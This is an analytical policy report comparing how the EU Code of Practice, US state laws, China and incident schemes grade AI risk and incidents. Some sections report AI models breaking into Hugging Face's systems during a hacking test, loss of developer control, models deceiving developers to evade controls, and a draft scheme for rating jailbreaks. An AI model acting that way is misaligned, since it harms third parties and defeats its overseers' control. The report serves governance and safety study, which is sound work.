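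The Office could still object to both, because tiers must be "appropriate" and each provider must explain how using them keeps the risk acceptable. Alder's test does not cover criminals who use the model as an assistant, and Birch's does not cover a model that attacks on its own, though either could plausibly lead to a disaster. The Office could also object that chance alone might put a model in Birch's Tier 1. With 100 novices in each group, eight successes against four would be enough, and a difference of four people could easily be luck. The Office would find it harder to object that a provider tolerates too much risk, because the Code sets no level of risk to compare it with.

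### Should providers write their own tiers?

The main argument for letting providers write their own tiers is that the science is immature. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, found that data on the frequency and severity of harm remain limited for most AI risks. It also warned that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reviewed five research traditions and held a workshop with 22 experts on what rigorous, quantitative modelling of AI risk should look like. They produced an agenda of open questions and priorities. Researchers can't yet tell a regulator which test score corresponds to an unacceptable chance of disaster.

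A fixed score could also go out of date quickly. If the Code had set a cyber tier at 60% on a test from 2025, the tier would have become useless once every new model scored 95%. Anthropic dropped its own predefined tests partly because the best tests kept changing. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting said they expected the Code itself to need regular updates, along with guidance from the AI Office. They suggested updating it perhaps every two years, which would be slow for replacing an outdated test.

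Tiers might need to depend on how a company plans to release a model, as Meta's ratings already do. A company can't recall downloaded copies, so it has reason to set lower tier boundaries for a downloadable model and act earlier. A boundary shared by all models could be too lax for downloadable ones or too strict for those that stay on their developers' servers.

These are good reasons for letting providers choose their tests, but much weaker reasons for letting them choose how much risk the public should bear. Suppose two providers agree on all the evidence and estimate a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that their model will help someone kill 1,000 people. One accepts the risk, while the other withholds its model because it never accepts a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 for a harm that severe. Both could claim to follow Measure 4.2, and better science would not settle their disagreement. The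 people who might die have no formal part in either decision. The Code only asks providers to describe whether outsiders influence the decision, so a provider could answer that none do.

Providers also have an interest in lenient tiers, and they know their own test results. A company whose model scores 55% can set the boundary at 60%. If it later moves the boundary, it must record how and why in a changelog, but the changelog does not cover its first choice. A company could also satisfy the rule requiring an unreached tier by defining one that no model is likely to reach for decades. The forecast in Measure 1.1 helps to check this, because the AI Office would see from an expected date of 2050 that the tier has little practical use.

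The chapter does set common numbers for security. Providers must protect their models from theft by outside attackers who do not work for a state. Samwald and colleagues define such attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. There is no exact science behind these figures either, but they give every provider roughly the same attacker to plan for. The drafters could also have set a common severity boundary, such as €1 billion in damage.

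A boundary can describe how bad a harm is without making smaller harms acceptable, as the levels in Britain's National Risk Register do. A defender of the Code could object that the two numbers have different political weight, because one concerns a company's own security while the other might look like official permission to cause up to €999 million in damage. Providers already have to estimate severity under Measure 3.4, so common bands for money and deaths would add little work. The bands would not suit harmful manipulation very well, since the damage to an election is hard to count, but they would suit the other three specified risks better. Each provider could still write its own capability tiers.

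### Practice since August 2026

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which matters just to the few signatories with the most advanced models. Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Act still obliges Meta to assess and reduce systemic risks if it provides one of these advanced models, but Meta has not promised to use tiers to do so.

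OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for all four of the Code's specified risks. The Code seems to have had some effect, since these risks include harmful manipulation and OpenAI had previously dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that shortly before enforcement began, the company set out how its work fits the Code.

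Other signatories have capability thresholds that could serve as tiers, but some would need more detail. Google DeepMind, for example, would need a way to measure the "severe scale" in its weapons threshold.

The AI Office can see every provider's tiers in full, although outsiders may never be able to. Signatories must give the Office unredacted access to their frameworks within five business days of confirming them. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to make them apply the Code consistently. Supervision could therefore make providers' tiers more alike, even though the Code does not require this.

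At the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office commented on "marginal-risk" clauses, such as the one that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release. The Office stressed that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. This limits how far a provider may relax its tolerance in response to a rival, but it doesn't set the initial tolerance.

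The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one. The provider must still follow the rules on tiers and acceptance.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. In a letter, researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its powers confidently. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

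The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered model safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The questions about model safety could well extend to tiers, but Mondaq does not mention tiers. The Commission has not named the recipients. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

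The EU's evaluation unit has only 36 people for this work, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If eight providers each defined three tiers for each of the four specified risks, the unit would have 96 boundaries to examine, many with their own tests, compared with 12 under a common scale with three tiers for each risk.

A serious incident might give the Office reason to examine a provider's tiers more closely. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face less than a month before the new powers took effect, and experts told Soares that the case illustrated both loss of control and cyber attack. Under the Code, a provider must reassess its framework if an incident involving its own model or a similar one probably indicates that the risks from at least one of its models are unacceptable. A break-in by one company's model could therefore oblige other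 companies to check whether their cyber tiers are still adequate. Measure 9.3 separately sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, gives more detailed guidance on another part of the Code, Commitment 8, which concerns who at a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It analyses the legal meaning of the text, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. The same method would work for Measure 4.1. Without any amendment to the Code, a report on that measure could explain what makes a tier "appropriate" or how to choose a safety margin.

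A harmonised standard would carry more legal weight than such a report. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the Code as a temporary measure until such standards exist, and gives an expected wait of three years or more. If that period runs from the Act's entry into force, the standards would arrive in August 2027 at the earliest. The European draft standards on quality and risk management are for high-risk systems, so fixed tiers for general-purpose models would need separate work. The risk management draft also lets the provider choose the scale, which is a discouraging precedent for fixed tiers. Signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these address the same subjects as the Code, but the main ones on AI risk don't set a scale either.

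## Catastrophe thresholds in US state laws and risk grading in China, 2024 to 2026

US state legislators have been more willing than Europe's drafters to set numerical thresholds for catastrophe. California, New York and Illinois now define "catastrophic risk" by number of victims and monetary damage, using the same figures. China's national framework grades AI risks on several levels, but by other criteria.

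### California's vetoed bill

The first attempt had only half of its numbers. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, listed four kinds of "critical harm" that a model might cause or materially enable:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- cyber attacks on critical infrastructure that result in mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if the model carries them out or gives precise instructions
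- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", so a developer whose model might help to kill 30 people could have argued that the term didn't apply. The item on weapons also set no monetary threshold, so a radiological attack that killed few people but made a city centre unusable, at a cost of $10 billion, could have qualified only under the last item.

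An earlier version of the bill had a stricter causal test. It covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The final bill required only that the model cause or materially enable the harm, though it excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

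The bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), he objected that large AI systems would face strict rules even when they did the simplest things. That objection concerned how much the bill would regulate rather than where it drew the line between harms.

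### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California tried again with SB 53, which became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in an online collection of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

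- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyber attack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The figure of 50 people was a late change; a mid-2025 draft had more than 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. If an AI agent acting on its own stole $20 million from each of 60 companies over a year, the draft would probably have covered the $1.2 billion total as one scheme. Under the final law, a court might treat the thefts as 60 separate incidents, each far below the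 damage threshold.

The second item leaves a larger gap. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on hospital computers and 200 patients die, the model acted under human oversight. The attack would therefore not meet the definition unless the model also escaped someone's control. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave the gang precise instructions, at least if the deaths counted as mass casualties.

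The law also excludes information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous instructions by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same ones. This prevents some of the "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum, because one careless release doesn't change the baseline for other developers. The exclusion applies only to information, not to what models do on their own.

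### Where the line falls

California's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, implies a value of $20 million per person, against about $100 million per death in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. California's threshold is 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money than the lowest figures that fit OpenAI's wording. A nerve agent attack that killed 300 people would be catastrophic in California but not severe under OpenAI's framework. A developer with such a framework has to either consider smaller disasters for the state than for its own purposes or lower its own threshold.

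The state threshold for catastrophe is low by the standards of Britain's National Risk Register. An event that kills 51 people or costs $1 billion (roughly £750 million) is "moderate" on that register, the third of five levels.

The definition's casualty and damage thresholds apply separately, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither. The law counts a serious injury the same as a death, so an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths meets the casualty threshold. The law does not define "serious injury".

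The law defines probability even less precisely than severity. A risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law gives no percentage above which a risk is material. Two developers could agree that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of helping someone kill 10,000 people, and still disagree about whether the law covers that risk.

The legislature gave reasons in its findings for wanting more transparency, but not for setting the threshold at 50 people. That figure may also be hard to revisit. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation, but SB 53 does not. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in twenty years will be worth about $554 million in today's money, so the property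 threshold will gradually fall in real terms relative to the fixed threshold for people.

### New York and Illinois adopt the definition

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, initially set its own threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

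It also set a demanding test for harm caused by a third person. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the terrorist's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer with 100 million users could have argued that an attack by one of them was possible but not a probable consequence of its activities.

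New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals and replaces the entire original article. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that "catastrophic risk" replaced "critical harm". The new definition repeats California's almost word for word, with the same exclusions and the same three kinds of conduct.

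Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place their heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these thresholds "materially identical".

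| Law | People dead or seriously injured | Damage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million, except for weapons | No release at unreasonable risk |
| New York RAISE, as passed June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No release at unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework |
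| New York RAISE, as amended March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | The same, with yearly audits |

This is real convergence between legislatures that have the power to enforce it, and New York gave up a threshold it had already passed. But copying is weak evidence that 50 is the right number. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions a more ordinary reason for it: differences between the two bills had raised concerns about a patchwork of rules for companies that operate nationally.

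The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) goes further, calling the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard" because the leading developers will operate in those states anyway. That seems right as long as Congress does not legislate in this area. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### What a developer must do

Under the three laws that are in force or yet to take effect, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies and how it decides on release. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model, follow its own framework and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Separate duties cover incident reporting. None of the three laws prohibits the release of a dangerous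 model.

The laws set a single threshold for harm, with no tiers above it, so a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of 5 million deaths create the same duties. Developers' own thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", but these are tiers of capability that each company defines for itself. The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach to tiers but, unlike the state laws, doesn't fix the severity of the harm.

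Because companies must follow their own frameworks, a company breaks the law if it continues development past a threshold where it promised to halt, but not if it never made the promise. It can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, had allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

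Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents to report each year from 2028 on whether a large developer has substantially complied. The auditor can find that a company ignored its own threshold, but the law provides no scale for showing that the threshold was too high. A New York bill of May 2026 suggests one possible remedy. The State Senate's text would require a state office to review regulations on developers' frameworks every year and update them as the science of catastrophic risk changes.

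Two other California laws from September 2026 concern who assesses AI systems, and neither appears to define levels of harm. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, according to a California State Senate press release, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two levels in an earlier version of SB 813, "minimum compliance" and "advanced safety", but these graded how far a system exceeded its legal requirements. The voluntary White House accord of the same month covers companies' internal controls and outside auditors, and does not seem to set severity levels either.

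### For and against counting deaths and dollars

The argument for a numeric threshold is that a law needs terms a court can apply. California's legislature wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and a threshold of 50 people is far easier to apply than "mass casualties" or Google DeepMind's "severe scale". A prosecutor doesn't have to persuade a judge that 60 deaths are a catastrophe, and companies know in advance which disasters they must plan for.

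A numerical threshold helps less before an accident than after one. When a model is released, nobody has died yet, so the dispute will be about whether the developer should have foreseen a material risk of more than 50 victims. A company can accept the threshold and still disagree with the risk estimate. But the number limits the argument to probability and causation, which experts can examine.

Critics can fairly object that some of the worst things an AI system might do cause no deaths or property damage. For example, a model running without supervision could change the result of a national election by sending false polling information to millions of voters. That would kill no one, and it is hard to say what property it would damage. Secret surveillance of a religious minority would probably fall outside the state laws' definitions too. In the EU, both could count as systemic risks, because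 the AI Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. None of the state laws counts a fall in the value of shares as property damage, even though that loss is easy to measure in dollars.

SB 1047's clause on harms of "comparable severity" would have covered few additional harms, because it was limited to public safety and security. A broader clause would cover more, but someone would have to decide how many suppressed votes are comparable to 50 deaths. Leaving elections and discrimination to other statutes is defensible for a disclosure law aimed at a handful of companies. It would be much harder to defend in a general scale of AI harm, because the scale would omit a stolen election entirely.

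### Several levels in China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the country's cybersecurity authorities released in September 2025, covers risks to society and national security as well as technical failures and misuse. Its grading principles set out five levels of risk, from low to extremely severe, based on the setting in which an AI system is used, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use.

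A medical chatbot in one village clinic would therefore differ on the third factor from the same chatbot used for the same purpose on 100 million phones. The EU's use classes would treat them alike. The Chinese levels appear to be qualitative, with no number of deaths or sum in yuan at the boundaries, so two assessors could place the same chatbot a level apart. The framework is guidance and has no penalties of its own. It is unclear whether a national standard has since given the levels measurable boundaries.

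Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It resembles the Western company frameworks. For each danger, it sets a red line marking a risk that the developer must not accept and a yellow line that gives early warning. Below the yellow line, a model is in a green zone and the developer can deploy it with routine monitoring. Between the lines, it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend deployment or development.

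The lines depend on what the model can do, who might misuse it and where it operates, so they cannot be converted into a number of victims like California's threshold of 50. The laboratory tested leading models against the lines in 2025 and found that none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, a danger that the three American laws do not list.

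## Grading AI incidents, 2023 to 2026

A past event should be easier to grade than a risk because nobody has to estimate its probability. Nuclear officials have used the INES scale to grade events for decades. For AI, some schemes rate the harm an event caused, while others rate how quickly an authority needs to hear about it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that proposed reporting systems differ and even conflict in their designs and policy goals.

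### The OECD's five terms

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared more than 30 laws, standards and other frameworks before it proposed a vocabulary for AI incidents. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, separate harm that has occurred from harm that could occur, and grade both:

- AI hazard: an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident
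- serious AI hazard: an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster
- AI incident: an event in which AI directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or related legal obligations, or harms property, communities or the environment
- serious AI incident: an event in which AI leads to a death or to a serious form of one of these harms (a disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible)
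- AI disaster: a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources

A single death makes an incident serious, but no other boundary is set by a number. The definition of a disaster, which follows those of the UN's disaster agency and the Red Cross federation, depends partly on the victims' resources. If an AI failure cut off the water supply to 20,000 people for a month, it might be a disaster on a small island but only a serious incident in a large country that could send tankers. Taking resources into account helps a government decide who needs assistance but makes disasters in different places hard to compare. Perset and Aranda also allow each jurisdiction to define seriousness differently.

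The five terms don't form a single severity scale either, because the definitions don't rank serious hazards against incidents. Near misses count as hazards, so a narrowly averted attack that could have killed thousands is a serious hazard, while a minor copyright violation is an incident.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turned the vocabulary into a form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. Severity is mandatory, and its options are the five terms plus "other". Deaths, injuries and economic losses go in an optional field, so someone could report a disaster without giving any figures. Anyone may submit a report, including the company that built the system and the people it harmed, and the two could easily choose different grades for the same event.

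### Thirteen ratings for each incident

The research centre CSET published a more detailed framework in 2023. Perset and colleagues describe it as a taxonomy with 70 criteria covering the AI system, the sector, the organisations and people involved, and the types of harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, uses it to annotate its entries.

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm. It bases ten on CSET's work and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". A language model assigns the levels based on the reports in the database.

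An incident therefore gets 13 ratings instead of one grade. An incident in which a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg may rate above Negligible for physical harm and Negligible for almost everything else. This avoids weighing different kinds of harm against each other, but it makes the totals easy to misread, because Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If 1,000 incidents each killed someone but caused no other type of harm, 12,000 of the 13,000 ratings would be Negligible.

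There is still little evidence that the ratings are reliable. According to MIT, the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but the article that should support this has not been published yet. The comparison also depends on how often the experts agree. If two experts chose the same level in only six cases out of ten, a classifier could match that rate and disagree with the consensus in the other four. MIT's team has used spot-checks to improve the classifier and expects some errors to remain.

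Better classification would not make up for missing reports. The database relies on voluntary submissions, which vary in quality and do not represent all incidents equally, so MIT advises readers to treat any trends as indicative only.

Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that calculating a rate of harm requires dividing the number of harms by the number of opportunities for harm. Suppose that reports of unfair rejections by hiring software rise from 100 to 200 a year while the number of applications it screens rises from 10 million to 40 million. The rate of reports falls from 10 to 5 per million applications, even though the count doubles. Regulators can calculate a rate for self-driving cars because they know how many miles the cars drive, but nobody knows how many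 decisions hiring software makes, since employers don't have to disclose the number.

### Deadlines in the EU

EU rules on AI incidents have no named grades above "serious", but they give providers less time to report some outcomes than others. Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice sets deadlines for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 73 of the AI Act sets similar ones for high-risk systems.

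| Outcome | Code, Measure 9.3 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the deadline for the first report is counted from when the provider learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The provider must update its report at least every four weeks while the case is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

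These deadlines make more sense as a measure of urgency than of severity, since a serious breach that injured nobody must be reported sooner than a death. After a breach, an intruder may still be inside the network, and other companies may have the same weakness, so a warning on day five could prevent further damage. The deadlines also do not separate small disasters from large ones, since a provider has ten days to report an incident whether it killed one person or 500. The Code calls for more detail about severe incidents but gives no method for measuring severity.

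Reports under the two sets of rules also go to different bodies. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, while providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office. The Commission published a reporting template for the general-purpose model providers on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

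Providers of high-risk systems have had to wait longer for final guidance. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidelines on Article 73, seeking to align them with the OECD's work where possible. According to DLA Piper (2025), companies wanted guidelines because many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. For example, the Act doesn't say when harm to someone's health becomes "serious".

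The consultation closed on 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not seem to have published it. European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces an undated notice that lists the guidance among documents the Commission would develop during 2026. The delay may not matter much, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, and until they apply, Article 73 probably covers few systems, if any.

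### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The term covers four situations:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to harm such as a death or an injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm.
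- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, appears to use much the same list but allows only 72 hours. A developer that operates in both states would therefore usually have to meet New York's deadline.

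California's thresholds vary widely between the four items. One injury is enough if it results from a loss of control, while the item on catastrophic risk requires more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. Few people would call this breach trivial, but it falls below both catastrophe thresholds.

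They also object that most of these duties begin only after someone has confirmed a harm. A developer may discover within hours that a thief has copied its model but never learn what the thief did with it. Under the World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Of California's four items, only the one on deception does not require a confirmed harm. Earlier reporting would bring authorities more false alarms, so Gomez and colleagues would limit automatic escalation to a few dangers, such as stolen weights and help with weapons of mass destruction.

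California's catastrophe threshold may also appear in federal law. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the company's proposed law would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm above that threshold. A federal judge would have to approve a suspension. The article adds that none of the recent AI incidents caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage. A scale that started at California's threshold could not be used to rank those incidents.

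### A draft score for safeguard failures

Some failures deserve a rating before they have harmed anyone. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The draft concerns only jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four components, each with a score from 0 to 3:

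- capability gain: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do
- capability scope: how many different kinds of task it works for
- ease of deployment: how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- ease of discovery: how easily an attacker could find it

Capability gain and scope represent severity, and the two measures of ease represent likelihood. The scheme adds up the scores and converts the total into a rating from low to critical.

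Adding ordered scores can hide important differences. One jailbreak might score 3 for capability gain, 3 for scope and 1 for each of the two kinds of ease, while another scores 1, 1, 3 and 3 in the same order. Both total 8, although the first gives a lot of help to a few skilled attackers and the second gives a little help to many unskilled ones. The draft reduces this problem by letting capability gain limit how far the other scores can raise or lower the result.

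"Severity" in this scheme means how much help an attacker gets, not how much damage follows. The baseline also changes over time, as it does in the companies' marginal assessments. A jailbreak that scores 2 for capability gain in 2026 might score 0 in 2028, even if an attack using it would damage a hospital just as much. The scheme suits a security team deciding which flaw to fix this week, but not a regulator comparing one year with another.

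The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime. The scheme closely resembles one that Anthropic proposed in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so Anthropic at least may find it easy to adopt.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how differently these schemes can grade one event. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (copies of a model that act on their own) had taken part. There were no known deaths or injuries.

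| Scheme | Basis for the rating | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD terms | Harm to Hugging Face's property | Incident, or serious incident if the harm to property was serious |
| MIT tracker | Harm in each of 13 categories | Negligible for physical harm, possibly higher for property damage or financial loss |
| Code, Measure 9.3 | Type of outcome | Serious cybersecurity breach, with a five-day deadline |
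| AI Act, Article 73 | Harm from a high-risk system | Probably outside its scope |
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophe or deception | Not reportable unless the deception item applies |
| Forum's draft | A way past a model's safeguards | No rating, unless a jailbreak was involved |
| Framework from Gomez and colleagues | Loss of control by the developer | Immediate escalation, if the assessors agree that OpenAI lost control |

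The Code gives the clearest answer, though it arguably doesn't apply to unreleased models. Its provision on tracking incidents covers "the entire model lifecycle", but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research before release. If the duty did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI knew. OpenAI says it found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July. That would have made a report due by 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended.

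California's deception item is harder to apply. Its exception covers tests designed to provoke deception, and a hacking test is not, so the exception might not protect OpenAI. But a prosecutor would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI itself and that this deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and breaking into another company doesn't establish either.

INES relies on public officials to grade an event, but none of these schemes does. The person who fills in the OECD's form chooses the severity, MIT's classifier assigns the levels, and a provider works out for itself which of the Code's deadlines applies. An AI regulator could investigate the break-in and impose a fine without rating the break-in on a severity scale. Reports under the Code go to the AI Office, so the public may never learn how a provider classified an incident.

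Governments will face the same problem when they warn each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It is unclear whether the two governments have agreed on how serious an incident must be before they report it. Using the OECD's term "serious incident" would not set that threshold, because each government could still decide for itself what "serious" means.

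### Cumulative and multi-system harm

Many AI harms don't come from one identifiable event. Gomez and colleagues tested a framework of eight criteria on ten incidents and variations of them. The framework sorts incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call for shared information or support ("alert"), and those that need no international response ("discard"). It classed five of the incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of those classed as "discard" was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

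The framework worked well for severe events with a clear start and link to AI. One harder case was Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought a single image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while all the images together would rate 4 or 5. Their framework groups incidents that share a root cause, and this group was escalated.

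However, the severity scale did not clearly support that result. By the scale's quantified descriptions, the deepfakes reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have rested partly on the assessors' judgement. Adding a category for psychological harm, as MIT has done, could help with part of this problem. But MIT's scale still rates incidents one at a time, and MIT acknowledges that the scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

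The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already deals with accumulation by requiring financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. The thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. AI companies could count affected users in much the same way, but they would find it harder to count the people in deepfake images, who may never have used the product.

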